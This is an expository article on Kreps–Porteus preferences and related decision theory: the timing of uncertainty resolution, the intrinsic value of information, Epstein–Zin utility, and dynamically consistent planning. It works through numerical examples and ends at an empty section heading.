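# Kreps–Porteus preferences: caring about when uncertainty is resolved

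## Expected utility and the date of a coin toss: the question before 1978

In decision theory and economics, an agent with Kreps–Porteus preferences cares about when a risk resolves, even if learning the outcome sooner changes nothing the agent can do. The preferences are named after Kreps and Porteus, who gave axioms for them in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory* (1978). Economists have since built on their model to study asset prices, precautionary saving and business cycles. Expected utility, the older theory of choice under risk, rules out such preferences, as the example of a single coin toss shows.

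Suppose a person will consume 5 units at date 1. At date 2 she will consume 10 units if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. She cannot save or borrow. The toss can take place at either date. If the toss is at date 1, the tree of possible events forks immediately, and she consumes her 5 units knowing whether 10 or nothing will follow. If the toss is at date 2, the tree forks only after she has consumed her 5 units, so she consumes them without knowing what will follow. Economists call the first case early resolution and the second late resolution. A tree that records both what she may consume at each date and when each uncertainty resolves is a temporal lottery.

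### Why expected utility ignores the date

In this literature, a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. An expected-utility maximiser assigns each outcome a number, its utility, and picks the lottery with the highest sum of utilities weighted by probability. The most important of the theory's few axioms is independence, which requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. For example, someone who prefers 4 units for sure to the coin toss must also prefer a 50% chance of the 4 units to a 50% chance of the coin toss, if the other 50% brings the same thing in both cases.

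A compound lottery is a lottery whose prizes include other lotteries. The usual approach is to multiply the probabilities, so a one-half chance of a ticket that wins half the time counts as a one-in-four chance of winning. Under this principle, called the reduction of compound lotteries, a compound lottery is worth the same as the one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities.

Seen from the start of date 1, the early tree is a half chance of "10 for sure" and a half chance of "0 for sure", while the late tree is a certainty of facing the lottery "10 or 0, half each". Multiplying the probabilities reduces both trees to the same lottery, a certain 5 followed by 10 or 0 with probability one half each. If her utility at each date is the square root of consumption, both trees are worth √5 + ½√10 + ½√0, or about 3.82. The equality does not depend on using the square root or on adding utility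 across dates. For any utility function U over the pair of consumption levels, both trees are worth ½U(5, 10) + ½U(5, 0), regardless of when the coin is tossed.

Chew and Epstein (1989) warn in *The Structure of Preferences and Attitudes towards the Timing of the Resolution* that someone who accepts reduction for dice need not accept it for news that takes a year to arrive. Textbooks often explain the axioms with stories about two-stage lotteries, in which the time between the stages is conceptual and people care only about the money at the end. When real time passes and people consume along the way, indifference between the early and the late tree is a separate assumption, and a strong one. Chew and Epstein prove that if preferences are continuous, plans stay consistent over time, and the person is indifferent to timing, then the person's later-period preferences must have the expected-utility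 form.

### News about income

Most people would say they want to know early whether a raise or a job is coming. That is not evidence against expected utility, because people can use early news about their income to make decisions, such as how much to save.

Suppose a person earns 100 now and will earn either 100 or 0 later, with equal chances. Her utility from consuming c at either date is √c, and she can save and borrow freely at no interest. If she learns the result first, she splits her total income evenly between the dates, consuming 100 at each after good news and 50 at each after bad. If she must choose her present consumption first, she has to pick one amount for both cases. The best amount is about 63.5, which is too little if the later income arrives and too much if it does not.

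| | Consumption if later income is 100 | Consumption if later income is 0 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| She learns first, then chooses | 100 now, 100 later (utility 20.00) | 50 now, 50 later (utility 14.14) | 17.07 |
| She chooses first, then learns | 63.5 now, 136.5 later (utility 19.65) | 63.5 now, 36.5 later (utility 14.01) | 16.83 |

The odds are the same in both rows, yet she would give up nearly 4 of her 100 units of present income to hear the result first. If she could not save or borrow, she would consume 100 now and either 100 or 0 later, which is worth 15 whenever the news comes. Early news is therefore valuable to her only because it improves her decision about how much to save or borrow. News that can improve a decision is called instrumental information, and news that cannot is called non-instrumental.

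Spence and Zeckhauser (1972), in *The Effect of the Timing of Consumption Decisions*, made the point for expected-utility maximisers in general, as did Jacques Drèze and Franco Modigliani in the same year. Chew and Ho (1994), in *Hope*, summarised the joint result by saying that such a consumer always prefers early resolution when she is able to plan. Strictly, early resolution never makes her worse off, because she can ignore the news and do anything she could have done without it. She gains whenever the news would change her plan.

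The same argument has a mathematical form that matters later. Write v(c, y) for the total utility of consuming c now when later income turns out to be y, and p for the probabilities of the different incomes. If she must choose before she learns, the income lottery is worth

W(p) = max over c of Σ p(y) · v(c, y).

For any fixed c, the sum is linear in the probabilities. At each point, W equals the highest of these straight lines, so it is convex (it bends upwards). Its value at the midpoint of two lotteries is therefore at or below the average of its values at the two ends. In the worked case, the midpoint is the unresolved gamble, with a value of 16.83, and the average of the ends is 17.07.

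Under ordinary expected utility, news can also affect decisions made before it arrives. In *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980), a planner decides how much farmland to pave for highways, knowing that paving is irreversible and that the future value of farms and roads is uncertain. The better the information due before the next round of paving, the less land the planner paves now. For a saver, earlier resolution of uncertainty may raise or lower consumption today, depending on the shape of the utility function.

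### What an observer of income choices would see

An economist who observes this person's choices among income lotteries, but not her saving, would see her pay for early news about a gamble even though the news doesn't change the odds. She would seem to violate the reduction of compound lotteries and to care about timing for its own sake. But her ranking of income lotteries is an induced preference, derived from her more basic preference over consumption and her unobserved saving decisions.

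Induced preferences also violate independence. Suppose all uncertainty resolves late. The gamble on 100 or 0 is then worth as much to her as a certain later income of about 41.6, its certainty equivalent. Let a second coin, also tossed late, decide whether she gets the sure 41.6 or the original gamble. Under independence, she should find this mixture as good as either of its parts, but it lowers her expected utility slightly, from 16.83 to 16.82. She would consume about 71 now if she were sure of the 41.6 and 63.5 if she faced the gamble, so the mixture forces her to compromise. The violation arises because she must decide how much to save before the uncertainty resolves. Her income choices do fit expected utility when every gamble resolves before her next saving decision. Epstein (1992), in *Behavior under risk*, calls such gambles timeless.

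A year after their first paper, Kreps and Porteus (1979) took up this connection in *Temporal von Neumann–Morgenstern and Induced Preferences*, comparing the preferences they had axiomatised with those that a hidden consumption problem induces. If a taste for early news about income can turn out to be ordinary planning, perhaps a taste for early news about consumption can too, even for the bare coin, with the planning hidden one level deeper.

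### Hidden decisions behind a taste for early news

Ergin and Sarver (2015), in *Hidden actions and preferences for timing of resolution of uncertainty*, work out how far that suspicion goes. Their example is a worker who may get a promotion some years from now. She has no savings and cannot borrow, so the news cannot change what she spends today, but she still wants it early. She may be taking some action that the economist does not see, such as choosing durable goods that suit a rich or poor future, or preparing herself mentally.

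They offer a cleaner case, in which a coin toss decides whether a student will attend school a or school b, and she has to buy a house near one of them. School b is worth 4 to her if she lives near it and 3 if she doesn't, while school a is worth 2 if she lives near it and 0 if she doesn't. If she learns the result before she buys, her expected utility is ½ · 4 + ½ · 2 = 3. If she buys first, the house near a is the better choice, and her expected utility is ½ · 3 + ½ · 2 = 2.5. An observer who records only schools and dates sees someone who faces a plain coin toss, has no choice to make, and wants the toss early.

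Their theorem concerns choices among lotteries whose prizes are menus, or sets of options left for the next period. Given continuity and independence for the first-stage lotteries, a person behaves as if she takes an optimal hidden action between the two stages of news if and only if she never prefers late resolution to early and never prefers a smaller menu to a larger one that contains it. The proof relies mainly on the convexity discussed above. A weak preference for early resolution makes the value of a menu a convex function. Every well-behaved convex function is the upper envelope of straight lines, and each line can represent one hidden action with its cost.

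Every preference that meets the theorem's conditions can be described as if it came from a hidden action, so observed choices of this kind cannot show whether there was one. Some hidden actions also cannot explain a preference about the timing of the coin toss. Ergin and Sarver also describe a student who finds it hard to rank schools and would rather know which ones are open to her before making the effort. She wants early news only when she still has a choice to make, so she is indifferent to the timing of a coin toss when she has nothing to choose at either date.

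The theorem does not cover someone who expects her ranking of lotteries to change as the date approaches, perhaps through anxiety, and who would therefore rather commit now to a smaller menu. It also does not cover someone who strictly prefers to learn the outcome later. An expected-utility maximiser with a secret decision to make might be indifferent to early news, but she would never strictly prefer to delay it. Chew and Ho therefore treat a choice of late resolution, made even though it hinders planning, as prima facie evidence of hope, meaning enjoyment of the wait. A choice of early resolution is much less informative, because people may make it either to plan or to relieve anxiety.

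Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki (2014), in *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?*, grant that an unmodelled planning problem could give early news about consumption some value, but they doubt that the value could be large without a more concrete account of what the person is planning. Their doubt seems right. Early news is worth half a unit in the house example because a wrong purchase is costly, and for consumption as a whole it is hard to name an equally important decision that the consumption figures leave out.

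The debatable case is therefore one in which planning matters as little as possible. Chew and Epstein describe a doctoral student about to leave for a month in France, all expenses paid. The student's comprehensive exams have been graded, but the results have not been announced. The student can learn them before leaving or after returning, and the holiday will be the same either way. Some people would want to know before leaving, some would rather wait, and some would not mind; Chew and Epstein consider the first two attitudes rational. In a second version, the exams are over and the student is waiting to hear which of two equally attractive schools has made an offer. Chew and Epstein expect more people to be indifferent about the timing here, since both outcomes are equally good. If they are right, people in the first version care about timing because of how it would feel to spend the month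 expecting a good or bad future, even though the news would not change their plans.

Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026), in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk*, call this a "pure psychic preference" about the resolution of consumption risk and distinguish it from the value of early news about income for planning. Expected utility cannot represent this preference because the two trees for the coin have the same final odds. By the late 1970s economists understood why a person might pay to learn her income early. In 1978 Kreps and Porteus took up the remaining question of whether a coherent agent may care when the coin lands even if knowing the result cannot improve any decision.

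## The 1978 model and the value it puts on information

Under expected utility, the early and the late coin are the same lottery, so no utility function can make the agent prefer one to the other. Kreps and Porteus therefore have the agent rank temporal lotteries instead, which they build backwards from the last date.

At the last date, a temporal lottery is an ordinary lottery over amounts to consume. One date earlier, it is a lottery over pairs, each with an amount to consume now and a temporal lottery for the next date. Repeating this step gives trees of any length. Every lottery resolves at the start of its own date, just before the agent consumes. The early tree gives equal chances of the pairs (5, 10 for sure) and (5, 0 for sure). The late tree gives the single pair (5, "10 or 0, half each") with certainty. These are different objects, so the agent may rank one above the other.

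The second item in a pair can also be a menu that she will choose from at the next date. Ergin and Sarver point out that Kreps and Porteus implicitly value a menu as highly as its best option. The coin example has no menus, but they matter once news can be useful.

### The axioms and the step they leave out

The first requirement is that at each date the agent has a complete and continuous ranking of the temporal lotteries that start then. She can compare any two of them, and if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. If she strictly prefers one lottery to another, small enough changes in the odds or the amounts do not reverse that preference.

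The agent's preferences must also satisfy independence, but only among lotteries that resolve at the same date. *Subjective Recursive Expected Utility*, by Klibanoff and Ozdenoren, extends the model to agents who form their own probabilities and keeps this axiom. They note that the axiom is weaker than ordinary independence to the extent that the agent cares about timing.

Finally, her ranking at date 1 must agree with her ranking at date 2. Suppose that, after consuming c at date 1, she will prefer lottery m to lottery m′ at date 2. Then at date 1 she must prefer a given chance of "c, then m" to the same chance of "c, then m′", with everything else in the tree unchanged. Chew and Epstein explain that otherwise there is some chance she will regret at date 2 what she chose at date 1.

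These axioms keep part of the reduction of compound lotteries. If two coins both land at date 1, the agent multiplies their probabilities as usual. But the axioms do not require her to be indifferent about the date at which a coin lands. A date-1 coin that decides whether she faces m or m′ at date 2 gives the same final odds as a date-2 lottery that mixes m and m′ in the same proportions, yet the axioms allow her to prefer one to the other. Economists often assume she is indifferent without saying so. As Chew and Epstein observe, anyone who defines preferences over probability distributions of consumption streams has already treated the two cases as the same.

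### From the axioms to a formula

At date 2 the agent's preferences satisfy the ordinary expected utility axioms, so she has a utility u for final consumption and values a lottery m at w, the expected value of u under m. At date 1 the same axioms apply to lotteries over pairs (c, m), so she values these lotteries by the expected value of some index of the pair.

The agreement between dates then restricts that index. With c held fixed, it must rank the possible lotteries m exactly as she will rank them at date 2. It can therefore depend on m only through w, and it must rise with w. Call it U:

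value at date 1 = U(c, expected value of what follows).

With more dates, the same construction repeats at each step back. The axioms require U to increase in its second argument but say nothing about its curvature there, and this freedom is where the attitude to timing comes in. Suppose a coin with probability α of heads decides between two futures worth w and w′. If it lands at date 1, the agent applies U to each future and then averages. If it lands at date 2, she averages the futures first and applies U to the result:

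early: α · U(c, w) + (1 − α) · U(c, w′)

late: U(c, α · w + (1 − α) · w′).

When U is convex in its second argument, the average of U's values is at least as high as its value at the average, so she prefers early resolution. When U is concave, she prefers late resolution. When U is linear, the two are equal and she does not care.

If U is linear in w, so that U(c, w) = A(c) + B(c) · w, the formula reduces to the expected value of a single utility function over consumption streams. *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021) states that agents whose tastes do not depend on past consumption are indifferent to timing if and only if they maximise expected utility. When U is not linear in w, as Kreps and Porteus stress, no single utility function over streams of payoffs can represent the ranking.

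The two lines are also equal whenever w = w′, whatever the shape of U. The model therefore predicts that the student in Chew and Epstein's second example, who is waiting to hear from two equally attractive schools, is indifferent about when the news comes. For the same reason, the model cannot represent curiosity. Ergin and Sarver consider it a drawback that the attitude to timing depends only on how good the possible futures are, not on what they contain.

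### Two agents and one coin

For worked values it helps to have a version of the model in units of consumption. Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, uses a family of formulas whose simplest member, without discounting, is

V = c + φ⁻¹(E φ(V′)).

Here V′ is the value from the next date on, φ is an increasing function, and φ⁻¹(E φ(V′)) is the certainty equivalent of V′. Measuring value by φ(V) instead of V gives the 1978 formula, with U(c, w) = φ(c + φ⁻¹(w)).

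Let φ(x) = √x. Then U(c, w) = √(c + w²), which is convex in w. If the coin lands early, the agent faces a total of 15 or 5, and the tree is worth (½√15 + ½√5)², or 9.33. If it lands late, the gamble on 10 or 0 has a certainty equivalent of (½√10)² = 2.5, and the 5 sure units bring the total to 7.5. She would give up to about 1.67 of the 5 sure units to learn the result early.

Chew and Epstein measure the strength of such a preference in probabilities instead. This agent values a fair coin tossed early as much as a coin tossed late that has about a 66% chance of heads.

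Now let φ(x) = 40x − x², which increases for x below 20. Then U(c, w) = w + 2c√(400 − w) − c², which is concave in w. The early coin is worth 8.82 to this agent and the late coin 9.19. She would be indifferent between a fair coin tossed early and a late coin with only a 46% chance of heads.

Both agents are risk-averse, since each values both trees below the expected total of 10. They differ in how their dislike of a gamble changes when they have more to start with. In the early tree, the agent weighs 15 against 5, with the sure 5 units included in both amounts. In the late tree, she weighs 10 against 0 and adds the 5 afterwards. The square-root agent minds the gamble much less when the 5 units are included. Risk lowers her value by 0.67 in the early tree and by 2.5 in the late one. The quadratic agent minds it more when they are included, with reductions of 1.18 in the early tree and 0.81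 in the late one.

Economists measure this dislike by absolute risk aversion, A(x) = −φ″(x)/φ′(x). Without discounting, the agent prefers early resolution if A never rises with x. With a discount factor β on the future, the condition becomes β · A(βx + y) ≤ A(x) for all positive x and y. Stanca credits this condition to Strzalecki. An agent with an exponential φ has constant A. However averse to risk she is, she is indifferent to timing if she does not discount the future and prefers early resolution if she does.

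### Partial news

The early coin reveals everything at date 1 and the late coin reveals nothing, but most news falls somewhere in between. By the usual standard, which comes from the statistician David Blackwell, one source of news is more informative than another if every expected-utility maximiser would rather have it, whatever decision she faces. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) sets out two equivalent definitions. In the first, the less informative source is a garbling of the other, meaning that one could produce its reports by adding noise to the better source's reports. In the second, the better source leaves people with beliefs that are more spread out around the same average. Many pairs of sources cannot be ranked this way, because each is better for some decisions.

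Stanca extends the definition to temporal lotteries. The late tree is a garbling of the early one, since replacing both "heads" and "tails" at date 1 with the same empty message turns the early tree into the late one. A tree with a date-1 report that is right three times in four lies between them. After the report, the agent assigns heads a probability of ¾ or ¼, then learns the result at date 2.

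| News at date 1 | Value if φ(x) = √x | Value if φ(x) = 40x − x² |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.50 | 9.19 |
| A report that is right three times in four | 7.93 | 9.10 |
| The result | 9.33 | 8.82 |

None of this news can change what either agent consumes. The square-root agent still values it, and values it more when it is more informative, while the quadratic agent prefers less information. Theorists call these attitudes an intrinsic preference for information and an intrinsic aversion to it. Both attitudes follow from the curvature of U, because more informative news spreads out the agent's beliefs, and therefore w, without changing the average of w.

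An agent who likes information can still prefer the less informative of two trees if their consumption risk differs. Suppose one coin flip decides whether the agent consumes 1 at both dates or 0 at both, and compare this with a separate flip for each date. Under the single flip, consumption at date 1 reveals consumption at date 2, so Stanca's order ranks that tree as more informative. But the single flip also removes any chance that a good date will make up for a bad one. The square-root agent values the single flip at 0.50 and the separate flips at 0.65, because that chance matters more to her here than the information.

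### Refusing news that would help

When the agent has a decision to make, information has planning value as well as intrinsic value. After each report she picks the best option on her menu, and the expected value of that option is a convex function of her beliefs. If U is increasing and convex, applying it to this value preserves the convexity, so a more informative source never makes her worse off if it is free, even when she can't use the information.

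With a concave U, the two curvatures have opposite effects, and the outcome depends on their sizes. Suppose that anyone who hears the coin's result at date 1 can drop a precaution and consume g more at that date, whichever way the coin fell. An expected-utility maximiser would choose to hear the result for any positive g. For the quadratic agent, a gain of 0.3 raises the value of the early tree from 8.82 to 9.09, still below the 9.19 she gets by waiting. She prefers to wait until the gain reaches about 0.41.

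The standard argument that free information cannot hurt, because one can always ignore it, fails for her. Even if she acts as though she had heard nothing, the risk has still resolved at date 1, so she is left with the early tree. She can keep the late tree only by declining the news.

The usefulness of the information does not make her refusal irrational. Her ranking is complete, her plans are consistent over time, and 0.41 is the point at which the information's usefulness outweighs its unwelcome timing. Whether real people have a U of this shape is an empirical question.

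### Does the formula leave out hope?

Pope and Selten (2010), in *Risk in a simple temporal framework for expected utility theory*, reject the axioms on two grounds. The first is that timing should matter less as an outcome approaches certainty. They argue that the 1978 utility can have this property only if it ignores timing altogether, because at every resolution date it is an expected value over outcomes.

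The coin example does not support this. If heads has a probability of 99%, the square-root agent values the early tree at 14.87 and the late one at 14.80, a gap of 0.07, compared with 1.83 for a fair coin. At 100% the two trees are identical and the gap is zero. The late lottery's value is linear in the probabilities only on the date-2 scale. The agent compares the trees on the date-1 scale, where U makes the late lottery's value a curved function of the probabilities that meets the early lottery's value at certainty.

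Their second objection, to independence itself, is harder to answer. Pope and Selten distinguish the satisfaction an outcome brings, whatever its probability, from satisfactions that depend on not yet knowing the outcome. In their example, a person may buy a 2-dollar ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of a million dollars mainly for the hope it gives her. Hope depends on the odds she faces while waiting. Mixing each of two gambles with a third changes those odds, so there is no obvious reason why her ranking of the two should stay the same. A Kreps–Porteus agent can prefer to wait, but she must find the wait equally good for any two gambles with the same expected value at date 2, which limits how well the model can describe hope or dread.

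### Liking information without expected utility

Grant, Kajii and Polak (1998), in *Intrinsic Preference for Information*, ask how much of this depends on the rest of the 1978 model. They drop expected utility at each stage and recursion, the rule that the agent values a tree by working backwards. This leaves an agent who ranks two-stage lotteries, receiving news in the first stage and the prize in the second.

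Grant and colleagues reason that just as a lover of risk welcomes a spread of outcomes around the same average, a lover of information welcomes a spread of beliefs around the same average. They show that an agent likes information exactly when her preferences satisfy a substitution property that resembles a love of risk over several goods at once. For smooth preferences, they also give a test based on the rate at which her valuation changes as a little probability shifts towards a particular belief. She likes information if this rate is always a convex function of that belief. In the Kreps–Porteus case the rate is U(c, w) up to a constant, so the 1978 test is a special case of theirs. They also give an example of a recursive agent who likes information but violates expected utility.

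Wakker (1988) argued in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* that any agent who keeps reduction but violates independence will avoid information in some situation. Dillenberger (2010), in *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior*, starts from a well-known pattern of choices that shows how this can happen. Most people prefer 3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of 4,000, but most also prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Together, these choices violate independence.

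Suppose such a person faces a draw that gives her a 75% chance of nothing and a 25% chance of getting to choose between the sure 3,000 and the 80% chance of 4,000. If she must choose before the draw, her options are a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, and she takes the second. If she learns the result of the draw first, she will take the sure 3,000 whenever she has a choice. Before the draw, this amounts to a 25% chance of 3,000, the option she likes less. If she foresees this, she will decline to learn the result before choosing, even though the information is free.

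She avoids the news because it would change her choice. If she had no choice to make, she would not mind hearing it, since she cares only about the final odds. The quadratic agent would mind even then, even though her later choices would be the ones she wants today. Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"*, noted that Wakker's defence of independence concerns a setting in which people multiply out the probabilities of mixed lotteries. In the Kreps–Porteus model, people do not multiply probabilities across dates, so the square-root agent can violate ordinary expected utility and still welcome all free news.

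Blackwell's result does not generally extend to agents outside expected utility. Safra and Sulganik (1995), in *On the Nonexistence of Blackwell's Theorem-Type Results with General Preference Relations*, show that for many kinds of added information, some decision maker would reject it.

Dillenberger's own model drops both reduction and independence. Its agent does not care when the uncertainty resolves as long as it all resolves at once, but may dislike learning the outcome in pieces. In the coin example, this agent would rank the partly reliable report below both full news and no news, whereas the two agents in the table rank it in the middle. Dillenberger believes that in most real situations people care both when news arrives and whether it arrives in pieces. An anxious student, for example, might want the final grade as soon as possible but would still rather wait than hear the mark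 for each question separately.

If an agent always likes information, its preferences can differ less from the 1978 model than one might expect. The two most popular replacements for expected utility are rank dependence, which reweights probabilities according to how good the outcomes are, and betweenness, which requires only that a mixture of two equally good lotteries be as good as either. *Preference for Information* (Grant, Kajii and Polak, 1996), the working-paper version of their study, shows that a recursive agent who likes information and has smooth preferences of either kind can depart from the Kreps–Porteus formula in at most one stage. The result does not extend to quadratic utility, a third alternative. *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Recursive Non-expected Utility Models* (Grant, Kajii and Polak, 2000) similarly shows that, under a weak preference for early resolution,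 the recursive forms of rank dependence and betweenness almost reduce to the 1978 model.

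## Epstein–Zin utility and consistent planning, 1989 to 2026

The 1978 formula does not specify the shape of U, so economists have to choose a particular function to calculate saving or asset prices. The usual choice came from work on a different problem, the rigid way the standard utility function treats time and risk.

The standard utility function is the expected sum of c^ρ/ρ over all dates, with ρ below 1. It makes an agent dislike variation in consumption over time exactly as much as she dislikes risk. Suppose ρ is ½ and two dates have equal weight, so that she ranks plans by the expected sum of √c. Consuming 9 units at one date and 1 at the other is then as good as consuming 4 at both, since 3 + 1 = 2 + 2. A fair coin toss between 9 and 1 at a single date is also as good as a sure 4, since the average of 3 and 1 is 2.

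Relative risk aversion (RRA) measures dislike of risks that are proportional to wealth or consumption. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution (EIS) measures willingness to shift consumption between dates. It is the percentage by which later consumption rises relative to present consumption when the return on saving rises by 1%. In the standard function, RRA is 1 − ρ and the EIS is 1/(1 − ρ), so each is the reciprocal of the other. But someone might be content to live frugally one year and well the next, and still refuse to let a coin toss decide whether she lives frugally or well. Duffie and Epstein (1992), in *Asset Pricing with Stochastic Differential Utility*, list this confusion of attitudes to risk and to shifting consumption over time as one of the two main complaints against the standard model of asset prices, along with the model's poor fit to the data.

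### A second exponent

Epstein and Zin (1989), in *Substitution, Risk Aversion, and the Temporal Behavior of Consumption and Asset Returns*, gave risk an exponent of its own, and Philippe Weil published a close variant in 1990. If c is consumption today, U′ the still uncertain value of everything from tomorrow on, and β the weight on the future, today's value U satisfies

U^ρ = (1 − β)c^ρ + β[E(U′^α)]^(ρ/α).

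In this kind of utility, called recursive, the agent first converts future utility U′ into its certainty equivalent, [E(U′^α)]^(1/α), and then combines that amount with current consumption c. The first step uses only α and the second only ρ, so relative risk aversion is 1 − α while the elasticity of intertemporal substitution remains 1/(1 − ρ). If α = ρ, the formula reduces to standard time-additive expected utility. If an exponent is zero, logarithms replace the powers.

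The attitude to timing follows from the 1978 test. Measure tomorrow's prospects by w = E(U′^α), and suppose that α is positive. In the same units, today's value is

[(1 − β)c^ρ + βw^(ρ/α)]^(α/ρ),

which is convex in w if α is below ρ and concave if α is above it. A negative α reverses the sign of both scales and leads to the same condition. The agent therefore prefers early resolution exactly when α < ρ, or in other words when RRA > 1/EIS.

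With ρ = ½ again, the EIS is 2 and its reciprocal is ½. The agent consumes 4 units for sure, then 9 or 1 depending on a fair coin toss. Each date has a weight of 1 to keep the arithmetic short. If the coin lands early, she faces a total value of (√4 + √9)² = 25 or (√4 + √1)² = 9, and takes the certainty equivalent of 25 and 9. If it lands late, she first takes the certainty equivalent of 9 and 1, then combines it with the 4.

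| α | RRA | Early coin | Late coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 13.24 | 11.17 |
| ½ | ½ | 16 | 16 |
| 1 (risk-neutral limit) | 0 | 17 | 17.94 |

Early news turns some of an agent's risk into unevenness over time, because once she knows whether she will get 1 or 9 units later, she faces only the gap between that amount and the 4 units she has now. This suits the first agent, who minds risk more than unevenness. The third agent does not mind risk at all but likes steady consumption, so she would rather combine her 4 units now with an average of 5 later than with a known 1 or 9.

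### Why her plans hold

An agent is dynamically consistent if a plan she judges best today still seems best to her when the time comes to carry it out. Kubler and colleagues state the test in terms of trees. If two trees differ only in what follows one branching point, and she prefers the first tree today, then on reaching that point she must also prefer the first tree's continuation to the second's.

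The backward calculation guarantees this. Suppose she will prefer continuation m to m′ if tails comes up. Replacing m′ with m raises U′ after tails and doesn't change U′ after heads, so the certainty equivalent of U′ rises, and U rises with it. Her best plan today therefore already contains the continuation she will want after each result, so she has no reason to revise it.

None of this requires her to reduce compound lotteries. The first agent in the table values two trees with the same final odds at 13.24 and 11.17, so she violates reduction, but she satisfies independence and never wants to abandon a plan. The person in Dillenberger's example, who changes her mind after the draw, satisfies reduction but violates independence.

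*The Structure of Intertemporal Preferences under Uncertainty and Time Consistent Plans* (Donaldson and Johnsen, 1985) gives the general condition for consistent planning. As Kubler and colleagues report it, plans are consistent if and only if today's utility contains the agent's utility in each future state. Chew and Epstein credit the same work with showing that consistency alone does not imply expected utility. Both pairs assume that the agent stops caring about outcomes that can no longer happen.

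Chew and Epstein proved that if a consistent planner is indifferent to when uncertainty is resolved, the planner's preferences must satisfy expected utility at every date after the first, and at the first date too if it is itself the continuation of an earlier one. A consistent planner whose preferences lie outside expected utility must therefore care about timing somewhere.

Consistency also makes the formula practical. Duffie and Epstein, who extended it to continuous time, point out that economists can still use Bellman's method, which breaks a lifetime plan into a series of choices between now and the next moment. Economists don't need to track past consumption, because it affects later choices only through the wealth it leaves.

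### Three properties, of which a model can have two

Economists would like a model in which plans are consistent, attitudes to time and risk are separate, and the agent can be indifferent to when uncertainty is resolved. Kubler and colleagues point out that no standard model has all three properties for every possible tree. Expected utility does not separate attitudes to time and risk. Epstein–Zin utility does, but the agent then cares about timing, except where α = ρ and the model becomes expected utility.

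Epstein–Zin utility separates risk aversion from the EIS, but not from the preference for early resolution of uncertainty. If an economist holds the EIS fixed and lowers α, the agent becomes both more averse to risk and keener on early resolution, so a change in her saving could reflect either. Epstein and Zin raised this difficulty themselves in 1989, and Weil wished for a model that would avoid it.

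Selden and Stux had proposed such a model in an unpublished 1978 paper. For each future date separately, their agent uses her risk utility to convert today's odds for that date's consumption into a certainty equivalent. She then adds up the time utilities of these certainty equivalents. The date of the coin toss does not affect those odds, so she does not care about it. With ρ = ½ and α = −1, she would value both coins in the table at 11.17. She is also indifferent to persistence, which matters to Stanca's agents. One flip that fixes consumption at two dates is as good to her as a separate flip for each.

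Kubler and colleagues note that this model and the recursive one have the same form when there are only two dates and consumption at the first is certain. A problem arises with a third date. Let time utility be log c and risk utility −1/c, with no discounting, so that RRA is 2 and the EIS is 1. Consumption at date 1 is fixed, and a fair coin is tossed at date 2. Heads gives 1 unit at date 2 and 10 at date 3, written (1, 10). For tails, the agent can plan either (1, 4) or (3, 2). She adds the logs of the certainty equivalents at dates 2 and 3, which ranks plans by the product of the two.

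| Plan for tails | Certainty equivalent, date 2 | Certainty equivalent, date 3 | Product today | Product once tails has come up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) | 1.00 | 5.71 | 5.71 | 4 |
| (3, 2) | 1.50 | 3.33 | 5.00 | 6 |

She plans (1, 4) but wants (3, 2) when tails comes up. At date 1, she reasons that heads might leave her with only 1 unit at date 2 whatever she does, so 3 units after tails would help little. She also wants to protect herself at date 3, when tails is the bad case. Once the coin has landed on tails, heads is irrelevant and that reasoning no longer applies.

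An Epstein–Zin agent with the same two attitudes compares the tails branches by themselves, as she will after the toss. With equal weights, (3, 2) is worth √6 to her and (1, 4) is worth √4. At date 1, the whole gamble is worth 2.76 with (3, 2) and 2.45 with (1, 4). She picks (3, 2) before the toss and does not change her mind afterward.

### When asset returns remove the conflict

The Selden–Stux agent is consistent in some situations. Kubler and colleagues study an investor who decides at each date how much to consume and how to invest the rest, with power functions for her attitudes to risk and to substitution over time. They prove that her choices are consistent if and only if the certainty equivalent of the return on her best portfolio is the same at every branching point of a given date, though it may differ between dates. Returns with the same distribution on every branch satisfy the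 condition, as do returns that are independent and identically distributed over time.

The proof uses the fact that, with power functions, the share of wealth the investor consumes does not depend on how wealthy she is. If she also faces equally good returns after good luck and after bad, her plans for the two cases differ only in scale, so news about her wealth gives her no reason to change her mind. The reversal above falls outside this case because consumption grows tenfold after heads and at most fourfold after tails.

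Under the same condition, an Epstein–Zin investor makes the same choices as the other investor, although only she cares about when uncertainty is resolved. The condition excludes the trees on which they would disagree. One such tree has equal consumption on both branches at date 2, when all risk about date-3 consumption is resolved. The safe return from then on would have to differ between the branches, which the condition forbids. Kubler and colleagues have therefore found a class of decisions in which the conflict does not show up, but no preferences that avoid it in general. The two investors would still respond differently to an offer of early news.

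Where the condition fails, the Selden–Stux investor can either commit to her first plan or foresee her later changes of mind and plan around them. Kubler and colleagues measure how much she loses by planning around them, as a share of consumption, using her preferences at the first date. In the coin example, accepting (3, 2) is equivalent to losing about 7% of her consumption at dates 2 and 3.

The loss is often smaller in more realistic cases. With asset prices calibrated to historical returns, a horizon of 60 years and an RRA of 10, it is about 1% or less if the EIS is at most 0.75. That covers most of the range from 0.5 to 0.8 that Crump and colleagues estimated from consumers' expectations in 2022. At an EIS of 1.5, which many asset-pricing models assume, Kubler and colleagues put the loss at about 4% in their introduction and about 7% in their detailed results. Either figure is too large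 to ignore, although their simulation allows only two states of the market at each date.

Fahrenwaldt, Steffensen and Jensen, in *Nonrecursive Separation of Risk and Time Preferences*, also build utility from certainty equivalents of consumption and encounter the same inconsistency. They look for an equilibrium plan instead of an optimal one.

### Does anxiety support the model?

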